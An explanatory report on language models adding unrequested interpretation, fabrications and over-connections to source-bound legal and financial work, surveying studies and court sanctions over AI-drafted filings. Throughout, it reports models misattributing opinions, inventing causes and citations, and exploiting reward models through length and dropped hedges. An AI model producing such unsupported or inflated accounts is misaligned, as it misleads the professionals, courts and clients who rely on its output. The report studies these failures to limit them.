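# Limiting unrequested interpretation by language models in legal, financial and institutional work

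## What extra interpretation is

Extra interpretation is any statement in a language model's output that goes beyond both the source and the task. It may be a characterisation, a cause, a link between two facts or a conclusion. Such additions often help in casual use, but they cause problems in a court filing, an investment memo or a police report, because a named person or institution is responsible for every sentence, including those that no document supports.

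A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions. When a user supplies a contract and a question, the model's answer draws on both the contract and patterns from its training, and the wording doesn't show which of the two a given phrase came from. This matters most in source-bound tasks, where the output may contain only what a given set of documents supports. Extracting the covenants from a loan agreement and summarising a witness statement are source-bound tasks, but drafting a negotiating strategy is not.

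Fabrication is inventing a source, quotation, event or figure. Misrepresentation is claiming that a real source states or supports something it does not. Unrequested elaboration is adding explanation, characterisation or advice that the user did not ask for. Over-connection is asserting a link that the source does not establish, such as a cause, a comparison, a trend or a shared identity between two names. Fabrications are false about the world and misrepresentations are false about a document, but elaborations and over-connections may be true. One sentence can contain several of these errors, so a checker has to split the output into individually checkable claims.

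### The loan covenant example

A hypothetical loan agreement caps the borrower's leverage ratio, here its debt divided by its yearly earnings, at 3.50 to 1.00. The lenders test the ratio each quarter, and the cap applies unless they consent otherwise. The borrower's latest quarterly certificate reports a ratio of 3.42. An analyst asks a model to extract the covenant and the current figure.

| Possible output | What the model did | Term |
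|---|---|---|
| "The agreement caps the leverage ratio at 3.50 to 1.00, tested each quarter, unless the lenders consent otherwise. The reported ratio is 3.42." | Restated the documents | Faithful extraction |
| "The agreement prohibits a leverage ratio above 3.50 to 1.00." | Dropped the qualifier about consent | Misrepresentation |
| "The borrower is close to default." | Added a characterisation | Unrequested elaboration |
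| "The ratio has climbed to 3.42 because of the spring acquisition." | Added a trend and a cause | Over-connection |
| "The borrower should seek a waiver before the next test." | Added a recommendation | Unrequested elaboration |
| "Section 7.11(b) raises the interest rate if the ratio passes 3.40." | Invented a clause | Fabrication |

A model can add meaning by leaving words out. If it states the figure for a cap correctly but drops the qualifier that allows the lenders to lift it, it turns the cap into an absolute prohibition.

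"Close to default" is a harder case because it has some basis. The ratio of 3.42 is only 0.08 below the cap of 3.50, and with debt unchanged, a fall in earnings of about 2.3 percent would bring it to the cap. A credit officer might well call that tight. But default is a legal condition that these two numbers cannot establish. Whether a ratio above the cap amounts to a default depends on other terms of the agreement, such as any period for curing a breach, and on whether the lenders consent. The analyst wanted a covenant and a figure but was also given a credit opinion that had not come from a credit officer.

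If the file mentions an acquisition in the spring, both facts are real but the causal link, "because of", is invented. "Climbed" is also unsupported, since the documents give one ratio and a trend needs at least two. If the file mentions no acquisition, the sentence contains a fabrication as well as the over-connection.

A small change in wording can change which term applies to a sentence. "According to the agreement, the borrower is close to default" is misrepresentation, because the agreement contains no such statement. The term also depends on the request. If the analyst had asked how much room the borrower has left under the cap, 0.08 would be the answer, not an addition.

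### Error types in published lists

Several published lists of model errors separate these cases, though they name them differently. The list that best matches the loan example comes from researchers at the bank BNY. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) gives a judging model ten error types to look for in summaries of financial texts. Five concern wrong or invented facts: swapped entities, wrong numbers, flipped negations, confused dates and made-up details. The other five are causal fabrication, unsupported inference, the merging of separate claims, omission of qualifiers and over-generalisation.

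The same researchers had a model write test passages designed to elicit each type, and these passages explain the types better than the definitions do. For causal fabrication, a passage reports two events side by side with no causal word between them. For unsupported inference, it gives raw figures without a conclusion, which leaves room for phrases like "this suggests". For omission of qualifiers, it hedges its main claims heavily, so that a careless summary turns "may acquire" into "will acquire".

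The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists evaluate how four AI assistants answered questions about the news in mid-2025. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) classifies the failures and gives examples. Perplexity reported that Czech law bans surrogacy, but the law neither permits nor forbids it. Copilot linked Elon Musk's resignation as a presidential adviser to public reaction over an alleged Nazi salute, with no evidence that one caused the other. ChatGPT called Donald Trump's way of setting tariffs "simplistic, even flawed" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. In this report's terms, the surrogacy answer is a misrepresentation, the resignation answer is an over-connection, and the tariff answer is an elaboration that became a misrepresentation when ChatGPT attributed it to RTBF.

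*DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) lists types of errors in dialogue summaries, two of which are useful for records of what people said. "Viewpoint distortion" is presenting a speaker's claim as fact, as when a police report states "the car was speeding" instead of "the witness said the car was speeding". "Wrong linking" is incorrectly connecting items that do occur in the conversation.

Courts also worry about who is entitled to draw a conclusion. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark built from Korean court decisions, uses the term "adjudicative overreach" for a model that goes beyond assisting the judge and makes a determination reserved to the judge. The paper notes that a model that invents a statute and a model that oversteps into judgment can earn the same accuracy score, although the dangers are very different. The benchmark asks models to mark prepared statements true or false, so it tests whether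 they recognise overreach, not how often they commit it unprompted.

The unasked recommendation in the loan example resembles adjudicative overreach but is milder, and one study offers some evidence on how models come to make such statements. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a summary as broader than its source if it dropped a quantity (turning a result about some patients into one about patients in general), moved a past result into the present tense, or turned a description into a recommendation. By that measure, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases. The Claude models overgeneralised much less often. All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the rates are old.

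For a set of medical articles, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in language models' summaries as in summaries by expert human writers. The human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles themselves in this respect, so compression alone does not explain the models' broader claims.

### How often models add interpretation

*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the most directly relevant study. It tested three tools on a task a journalist might set, answering questions using only the documents supplied. The 300 documents covered the litigation and policy dispute over banning TikTok in the United States, and included 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. The five questions ranged from a broad request for the dominant arguments for a ban to a narrow request for the arguments in one Supreme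 Court case, with testimony and page numbers. The tools received the questions along with 10, 100 or all 300 documents.

The tools were ChatGPT (running GPT-5), Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google's NotebookLM. NotebookLM uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it first searches a document collection and then answers from what it finds. It also attaches citations to its answers.

Of the 40 responses, 12 (30 percent) contained at least one unsupported statement. The rate was 13 percent for NotebookLM and 40 percent for each of the other two. Most of the errors did not involve invented names or numbers. The researchers started with an existing taxonomy that had categories such as misstated numbers and errors of time, but almost every error they found fell under "miscellaneous".

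Much of the extra interpretation followed two patterns, both of which appeared in all three tools. In the first, the tools described sources in ways the sources did not support, stating, for example, that an article was "written for a general audience" or that a filing was "intended for legal practitioners". In the second, the tools presented opinions as facts. For example, a senator's view at a hearing became a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok. Even when the tools hedged with a phrase like "is seen as", they did not say who held the view.

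In one of the most serious errors, ChatGPT presented a possible ban as American retaliation for Chinese policy, a connection that appears nowhere in the document it cited.

The paper concludes that models "don't invent facts; they invent interpretations", but its results include several fabricated quotations. The study covers one topic, one of its authors did all the annotation, and the models date from the summer of 2025. The sample was 40 responses, and the researchers call the findings directional.

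The number of responses per tool also differs between sections. The methods section lists 10 for ChatGPT, because its upload limit ruled out the 300-document condition, and 15 for Gemini, but the results section reverses the two. The 40 percent figures are unaffected, since 4 of 10 and 6 of 15 are both 40 percent. The reported error totals fit the methods section. If six Gemini responses were faulty, the reported averages add up to 36 errors, and the five rated most severe are 14 percent of that total, as the study states.

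Newer work in other fields supports the same conclusion about interpretation but is less reassuring about factual accuracy. *Faithful by Design* (2026) scored summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on six dimensions. The summaries scored worst on unsupported claims (mean 1.55) and second worst on factual accuracy (2.29), and their numerical results were often imprecise or wrong. Reviewers should therefore not treat Hagar and colleagues' findings as a reason to skip checking the numbers.

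In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026), models wrote explanations of data from personal sensors. They overreached mainly by asserting unsupported causes and expressing too much confidence, but made almost no unsupported inferences about timing when the prompt set no limits.

The EBU and BBC's figures look lower. They found significant editorialisation, meaning a point of view or value judgement that the cited content did not contain, in 141 (6 percent) of the 2,221 responses that referred to a participating broadcaster's material. Across all responses to the core questions, 6 percent had significant problems with opinion presented as fact, and 20 percent had significant problems with accuracy.

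These rates are compatible with the 30 percent from the TikTok study because the journalists counted only problems that could materially mislead a reader, whereas Hagar and colleagues counted any unsupported statement. The broadcasters' accuracy category also includes invented causes and overstated scope, which this report classifies as over-connection and misrepresentation.

### Why a wrong name is easier to spot

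Suppose the model had reported the borrower's ratio as 3.24. The analyst could open the certificate, find 3.42 and correct the figure in seconds. A wrong name can be corrected the same way, since the analyst can usually check either kind of error against one place in the source.

No single passage settles whether "close to default" is accurate. To reject the phrase, the analyst has to read the definitions, the default clause and any waivers, and confirm that none of them supports it. A colleague may still defend it as a fair reading. Readers also expect such phrases in a credit memo, so they have no reason to check it. Hagar and colleagues make this last point about interpretive errors in general, though they did not measure how well readers catch them.

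Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, provide a partial test with software in place of the reader. They generated false answers about company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, in nine categories that include unsupported inference, and checked them with a model-based detector. The detector missed 6.8 percent of the numerical errors and 26.4 percent of the unsupported inferences. Accuracy figures elsewhere in the paper imply a smaller gap in the same direction, with about 10 percent of the inferences missed.

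The paper's results for wrong names are inconsistent. The detector missed fewer wrong names than unsupported inferences in one set of figures, but more in the other. The experiment therefore supports the claim for numbers but doesn't settle it for names. The errors were also synthetic, and a person with the filing open may do better or worse than the detector.

Journalists in the EBU and BBC study said that working through a single response could take several hours, and poor sourcing made the evidence harder to find.

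## Why language models add unsupported interpretation

Language models add unsupported interpretation for several reasons. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, reviewed the research on unsupported output and found contributing factors at every stage, from collecting the training data to generating an answer. The causes that matter most for source-bound tasks are scoring that rewards guessing, training that favours long answers, overgeneralisation in summaries, and questions that require a model to combine information from several documents. Much of the evidence concerns factual errors, so applying it to interpretation takes some inference.

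### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models state falsehoods confidently because training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues argue that generating valid statements at this stage is at least as hard as recognising them. A model that generated only valid statements would give invalid ones very low probabilities, so anyone could use it to sort one kind from the other. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the rate of generated errors is at least about twice the rate of sorting errors. Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are hard to sort. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model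 at this stage should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

That matters less when the user has supplied a document containing the facts. The argument about scoring applies better to this case. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30 percent chance of answering a question correctly, guessing earns 0.30 points on average and abstaining (declining to answer) earns 0. Guessing has the higher average score whenever the chance of being correct is above zero.

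Kalai and colleagues propose setting a confidence threshold, t, deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, and stating this rule in the question. A guess then raises the expected score only if its chance of being right exceeds t. At a threshold of 50 percent, the deduction is 1 point, so a guess with a 30 percent chance of being right has an expected score of (0.30 × 1) − (0.70 × 1) = −0.40.

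| Threshold | Deduction for a wrong answer | Expected score of a guess with a 30 percent chance | Score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +0.30 | 0 |
| 50 percent | 1 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 75 percent | 3 | −1.80 | 0 |
| 90 percent | 9 | −6.00 | 0 |

The 2025 paper misprints the deduction at 75 percent as 2. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version in *Nature*, gives the correct figure of 3.

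Few tests work this way. Of the ten popular benchmarks that the 2025 paper lists, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent incorrectly, and abstained on 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent incorrectly, and abstained on 52 percent. The older model scores higher on accuracy alone, but with one point deducted for each error, it would average −0.51 per question, against −0.04 for the newer model.

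In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested whether scoring could discourage developers from adopting a safeguard. They ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Under the safeguard, each model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models (GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49 to 42 percent), so a developer who competes on accuracy has a reason to leave it out. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at deductions of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than a system that always abstained.

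SimpleQA questions have one right answer, but extra interpretation usually appears in longer output. The argument applies to longer output only if the scoring has the same flaw. Suppose a test checks whether a summary contains certain points and deducts nothing for additions. Adding a plausible cause, like the spring acquisition in the loan example, could raise the score by matching one of those points but could not lower it. Kalai and colleagues did not test this case. They also describe an incentive without measuring how much it affects any model's behaviour, and OpenAI accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

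### Training that favours longer answers

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually tune it on preferences. People or other models compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers train a second model, called a reward model, to give the chosen answer a higher score, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. If the people comparing answers tended to choose the longer one, the reward model can learn to reward length itself, which is called length bias.

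Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Long Way to Go* how strong the bias toward length was in early systems. They tuned small Llama models on three sets of preferences. On the set of long-form answers to questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2 percent of the gain in reward came from anything other than length. That share was 27 percent and 53 percent on the other two sets.

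They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On the question-answering set, judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the real reward model. The judges were language models too, and may also have favoured longer answers.

Later work has reduced the bias but not eliminated it. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a correction for length that raised the average benchmark score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a standard training method doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A corrected method kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the model's score on a chat benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8. The survey *Reward Hacking in the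 Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting style, above all length, as the most common way for models to earn reward without doing the task better.

Some corrections for the bias towards long answers have gone too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, pairing wrong answers with short and long correct ones. An older reward model favoured the long answers. Several newer ones penalised them, so that a short wrong answer could score higher than a long correct one. Preference training therefore no longer pushes every model towards longer answers.

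The same study also found that all five reward models gave higher scores to wrong answers stated directly than to the same answers prefaced with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding this hedge to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy in identifying them by an average of 22.6 percent. Training a language model on such scores could teach it to drop hedges, including those in the source text.

None of these studies counted unsupported interpretations. A long answer has more room for them, but also for evidence and qualifiers. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) provides a partial check. It had seven systems write research reports with citations and scored each main conclusion from 1 (faithful to the cited documents) to 5, with 3 or more meaning a material overstatement.

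Gemini Deep Research wrote the longest reports and overstated the most. Among reports by the same system, however, length was only weakly related to overstatement, and the relation was not statistically significant for any single system. Two of the systems wrote longer reports but overstated less when the researchers gave them the full text of their sources. A length limit alone is therefore unlikely to keep interpretation out.

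### Summaries that generalise too far

The study by Peters and Chin-Yee, which found that most models' summaries made broader claims than the original texts, also compared three prompts. One simply asked for a summary, one told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and one told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. Overall, the prompt asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with the simple prompt. The step-by-step prompt made no significant difference.

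The table covers summaries of 100 medical abstracts. Each figure is the number of summaries with a broad conclusion minus the number of abstracts with one.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that did better when asked for accuracy. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, much as people find it harder to avoid thinking of something when told not to. They did not test this explanation.

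One example is a trial of the drug dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes. The original conclusion was that either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". That phrase leaves out the doses, the comparison and the period, and adds a judgement about safety that the original did not contain.

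Peters and Chin-Yee offer two possible reasons for the tendency. People who compare answers during preference training may favour confident, widely applicable statements, which would fit the bias against hedging that Fein and colleagues found. Scientists also overgeneralise in their own papers, so the training text contains many examples. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that models may also overuse unquantified scientific claims because they overrate the claims' credibility. The models in that study consistently rated such claims higher than laypeople did.

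Singha Roy and colleagues tested 2026 models in the nearest equivalent to Peters and Chin-Yee's 2025 study. It is not a replication, because the systems they tested searched the web and combined many sources. On the largest of their four question sets, the share of conclusions that were materially overstated was about 27 percent for GPT Sol 5.6, 29 percent for GPT Luna 5.6, 52 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 60 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93 percent for Gemini Deep Research.

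A language model did the scoring. In a sample, a human annotator agreed with only 62 percent of the overstatements it flagged, so the true rates may be lower. The Claude models did worse than the GPT models in this study but best in the 2025 study. The studies used different model versions and tasks, so neither ranking is a reliable guide to a new task.

Some of the overstatement may have occurred because the systems had not opened most of the pages they cited. Luna opened 19 percent of them and Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent. For the rest, Luna relied on search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, which may have left out qualifiers further down the page.

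The researchers then supplied the full documents and told the models to match the strength of each conclusion to the evidence. The share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29 to 12 percent for Luna and from 61 to 25 percent for Sonnet 5. Neither change alone lowered the share as much. Specific instructions therefore helped in this study, whereas a general request for accuracy had backfired in the earlier one.

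### Questions that join documents

To answer a question about two companies or three years, a model has to link them with words such as "higher", "improved" or "because". *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 7,500 questions about US securities filings by 43 companies. A third of the questions concern a single passage, a third compare companies, and a third follow one company over several years. The models received the relevant passages, and three language models graded the answers. Human experts answered the same questions as a baseline.

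| Percentage of answers fully correct | One passage | Several companies | Several years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 92.4 | 82.7 | 85.9 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 43.0 | 43.6 | 43.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.6 | 28.9 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9 | 13.5 | 19.7 |
| Fin-R1 (tuned for finance) | 57.5 | 3.3 | 9.7 |
| Average of the 17 models | 28.8 | 10.1 | 14.4 |

Average accuracy fell by about 18.6 points on comparisons between companies and 14.4 points on questions about several years. The paper's abstract assigns these two figures to the wrong tasks. The strongest model overall, GPT-5 with web search, scored about 43 percent on all three tasks, so the average fall comes from the other models. Part of that fall is also unrelated to interpretation. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave empty or irrelevant answers to 1,517 of the 2,500 comparison questions.

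GPT-5's accuracy stayed steady, but its incorrect answers, meaning those with factual errors or contradictions, rose from 384 on single passages to 716 on comparisons and 592 on questions about several years. Its partly correct answers fell by similar amounts.

The types of error give more direct evidence that models connect information too readily. Across the 17 models, the comparison task produced 4,834 more unsupported comparisons than the single-passage task, often because a model drew a conclusion from partial evidence. Unsupported trends made up 8.43 percent of errors on questions about several years, a higher share than in either of the other two tasks. These counts lean high because an error counted if any one of the three graders reported it.

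The closed models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, differed from this pattern. On comparisons, they made fewer unsupported statements overall but contradicted the evidence more often. The evidence for an increase in over-connection is therefore stronger for the weaker models. All 17 models are older than the leading models of late 2026.

Two of the failures Jiang and colleagues describe show how such errors arise. In one, a model attributed another company's improvement in liquidity to CADIZ, whose own cash position had worsened. In the other, a model found the right revenue shares, 70 and 65 percent, but swapped the years, turning a fall into a rise. Both numbers were in the filings, so checking the figures alone would not have caught the error.

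In practice a system often has to find the passages itself, which makes comparisons harder. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the supplied passages with search results and tested a sample of 500 questions per task, GPT-5's best score on comparisons was 10.8 percent. For 57.6 percent of the questions about several companies, the search results lacked evidence on at least one company. A model that answers such a question anyway has to make the comparison with incomplete evidence.

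Newer models can also overstate a link between a document and a question. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six leading systems whether certain research questions had already been studied. Forty of the questions came from papers that appeared after the models' training, and the searches excluded those papers. When asked for a yes or no, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98 percent of the 40 to be unstudied, but only 8 percent of its ordinary answers said so plainly. Most of the others acknowledged that the question was open but described related work as having already covered most of it.

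The models made 43 claims that a cited paper came close to answering one of these questions, and 34 of the claims were wrong. When the models checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34, so they could detect most of the overstatements they had written.

Zyskind also tested how the documents themselves affect answers, using constructed questions that no paper had answered. When only the most closely related paper was replaced with one on the same general topic, the share of hedged answers, which suggested that the question was partly studied or left its status unclear, fell from 61 to 33 percent. A closely related document can therefore lead a model to draw an unsupported link even when it judges the question correctly.

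### What developers and deployers can change

Only a developer can change a model's original training text, its reward model or the tests that guide its development. An organisation that deploys a model can choose a different one, but a more capable model may not solve the problem. In Zyskind's comparison of 22 models, the more capable ones judged the questions more accurately but had a larger gap between their judgments and their ordinary answers.

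Deployers have some influence over guessing. In the *Nature* experiment by Kalai and colleagues, under a one-point deduction, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points per question when the prompt did not mention the rule and 0.18 when it did. The other three models also improved when the prompt included the rule.

They have more influence over overgeneralisation and over-connection, because they decide which documents the model receives and what it is asked to do with them. They can supply full documents instead of search excerpts, and check that the evidence covers every company or year before asking for a comparison. They can also avoid questions that assume one option is better. Singha Roy and colleagues observed more overstatement when a question asked which of two approaches was more promising, though they did not measure this effect separately.

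Some interfaces also let a deployer set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76 percent lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

A deployer can also separate the judgment from the writing. Zyskind used a fixed template to build each answer from the model's own yes-or-no judgment and its separate checks of the cited papers. With the template, the share of GPT-6 Astra's answers that plainly described an open question as open rose from 8 to 95 percent. In a test where all six systems read the same papers, telling them to state their judgment first raised the share only from 52 to 63 percent, because the text after the opening still overstated the earlier work.

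## Who is liable for what a model adds

Courts and regulators have so far placed most of the liability for a model's additions on the people and organisations that signed, published or acted on the text. The model is not a legal person, so nobody can sue, fine or discipline it. Its developer has rarely been held liable either. The main exceptions are companies that sold legal or investment judgments directly to the public, with no professional in between.

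No general law forbids extra interpretation, but an added sentence creates liability when it breaks a rule that already applied to the document. Which rules apply depends on who is writing to whom. "The borrower should seek a waiver" carries little legal risk in a bank's internal notes, but it may be unauthorised practice of law in a letter that the borrower paid someone without a law licence to write.

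### What a lawyer's signature certifies

A lawyer who files a document in a US court vouches for its contents. Under Rule 11, which is similar in the federal courts and Delaware's Court of Chancery, the lawyer certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, the legal contentions "are warranted by existing law". The federal version also allows serious arguments for changing the law, and it requires factual contentions to have supporting evidence or be likely to gain it. A lawyer may therefore argue openly that an old decision should apply to a new situation, but may not present that extension as something the court already held. Inventing a cause for an event in a statement of facts can breach the same rule.

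The outcome of the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd* depended largely on additions of this kind. The plaintiffs wanted the defendants to advance their legal fees, and a magistrate ruled for the plaintiffs. The defendants objected, and the plaintiffs' lawyers replied in a brief filed on 22 January 2026. Vice Chancellor Lori W. Will, the judge who heard the objections, describes what followed in her order of 1 July, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026).

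On 27 January the defendants told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyers admitted that they had revised the brief with a generative AI tool and not verified the citations. They attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review and filed a corrected brief, which kept the false statements of law but removed the quotation marks around them.

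One of them concerned *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real Delaware decision from 2002. Even the corrected brief cited it for the principle that fiduciaries (people such as directors, who must act in a company's interest) almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve. Will found no such principle in the decision, which concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit. Deleting the quotation marks had replaced a fabricated quotation with a paraphrase that misrepresented the decision. The paraphrase was harder to catch, because a reader can search a decision for a quotation but has to read the whole decision to reject a paraphrase.

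When the defendants pointed this out, the plaintiffs' lawyers replied on 29 January that the cited authorities were real and supported the arguments. They also complained that the other side should have discussed the errors with them before going to the court, and accused it of seeking a "litigation advantage". Will rejected the complaint in July, reasoning that lawyers confer to settle disputes between the parties and that false citations leave "nothing to negotiate or compromise".

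The lawyers claimed that the authorities were real, but Will's order refers to "non-existent citations" as well as misdescribed cases, so their claim does not establish how many were real.

The plaintiffs won the underlying dispute on 2 February, but Will left the question of sanctions open. The July order held that the duties of candor to the court and reasonable inquiry are "nondelegable", so a lawyer cannot meet them by relying on a paralegal, let alone a program. Will ordered Richard Rollo, who had signed the brief, and the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger to explain why they should not be sanctioned. Rollo had to provide a timeline of the tool's use and explain why the false propositions had stayed in the brief. The firm had to produce its AI policies and describe its training.

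The court ruled on 13 November. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and led a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. Rollo used the tool to help draft and condense arguments, gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without personally verifying the authorities.

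Will ordered Rollo to pay the court $2,500 personally. The reason was a "lack of care" in failing to verify the brief, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026), a register entry based on Law360's coverage.

The firm paid nothing. Delaware's Rule 11 makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances, and Will decided that the firm's safeguards qualified. Brinsa reports that a July 2025 policy required an experienced lawyer to check that anything AI produced was accurate and complete. Over 200 of the firm's staff had also finished its AI ethics training by the time Rollo filed the brief. These safeguards did not stop the brief from going out. Will did not order more training for Rollo, who had taken several courses on the subject and led the firm's own.

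### How courts divide the cost of a bad filing

Other courts have made firms pay. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers submitted decisions that ChatGPT had invented, then stood by them when the other side and the court objected. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records a single $5,000 penalty for which the lawyers and their firm were jointly liable. Loudon (2026), in *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing*, reports a later New York case in which the court imposed sanctions of $10,500 on a lawyer and his firm over a brief with fabricated citations and inaccurate quotations.

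A court may find every lawyer who worked on a filing at fault but penalise only some of them. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over false authorities in one brief. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports sanctions of $3,000 on two of them. The judge did not fine the third, the local lawyer, who had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

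Clients can also be penalized for false citations, although most never see them. In the *Ader* case, the court ordered both the defendants and their lawyers to cover the costs that false quotations had caused the plaintiff, according to American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The outcome was worse in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark dispute, where the court punished a lawyer's repeated false citations with a default judgment, so the client lost without a decision on the merits. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* attributes the severity to the lawyer's evasions and repeated errors.

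In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware declined to sanction a lawyer who had filed erroneous arguments drafted by AI, because the lawyer took full responsibility and disclosed the errors quickly. The court warned that further AI mistakes in the same case might lead to sanctions.

Using a specialist AI tool does not shift the duty to verify its output to the vendor. In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, decided in October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author had used unconfirmed propositions from an AI tool in Westlaw, a leading legal database. *Commit or Abstain* (Demir, 2026) cites the case along with two proposals to make the duty explicit. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. The Supreme Court of Texas gave preliminary approval in June to a rule under which anyone signing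 a filing represents that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Checking that a case exists would not be enough under either rule, because both also cover what the filing attributes to the case.

### How many cases courts have found

Charlotin's database listed 2,203 court cases on 19 October 2026, including 1,264 from that year. In 933 of the 2,203, or 42 percent, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. Demir took these figures from the database. A copy from 17 May 2026 had 1,455 cases, so the list grew by 748 in about five months, though some of the additions may be older cases that were found late.

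Charlotin's database generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal has found or implied that a party relied on AI-generated falsehoods, and has discussed AI in more than a passing reference. It also includes a few decisions in which a party alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. It leaves out errors that no one noticed, errors that lawyers fixed before filing, and false citations with no link to AI. It also doesn't count sound AI-assisted filings, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it. The database's growth may reflect more use of AI, more checking by opponents and judges, or more thorough collection.

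The 42 percent figure is a share of matters, not errors, and one matter can involve several kinds of error. The entry for *Mata*, for example, lists ten instances of fabricated case law, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. Any of the 933 matters may therefore also involve fabricated case law.

The database probably undercounts misrepresentation more than invented cases, because somebody has to read a decision to catch a misdescribed holding. Some judges check the citations themselves. In one case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania reviewed a motion and found eight places where the cited authorities did not support the proposition, came from the wrong jurisdiction or were misquoted. The judge had begun drafting a sanctions order before the opposing lawyers replied. They flagged one false quotation.

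### Information and advice in finance

Financial regulators distinguish information about an investment from a recommendation to buy or sell it. A model can turn a factual summary into a recommendation by adding half a sentence.

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest requires a broker to act in a retail customer's best interest when recommending a security. The SEC has not defined "recommendation" exactly, but it asks whether the communication amounts to a call to action and would reasonably influence an investor to trade. The more closely a text is tailored to a particular customer, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation. The statement "The fund returned 4 percent last year" is information, but adding that the fund would suit the customer's retirement account very likely makes it a recommendation.

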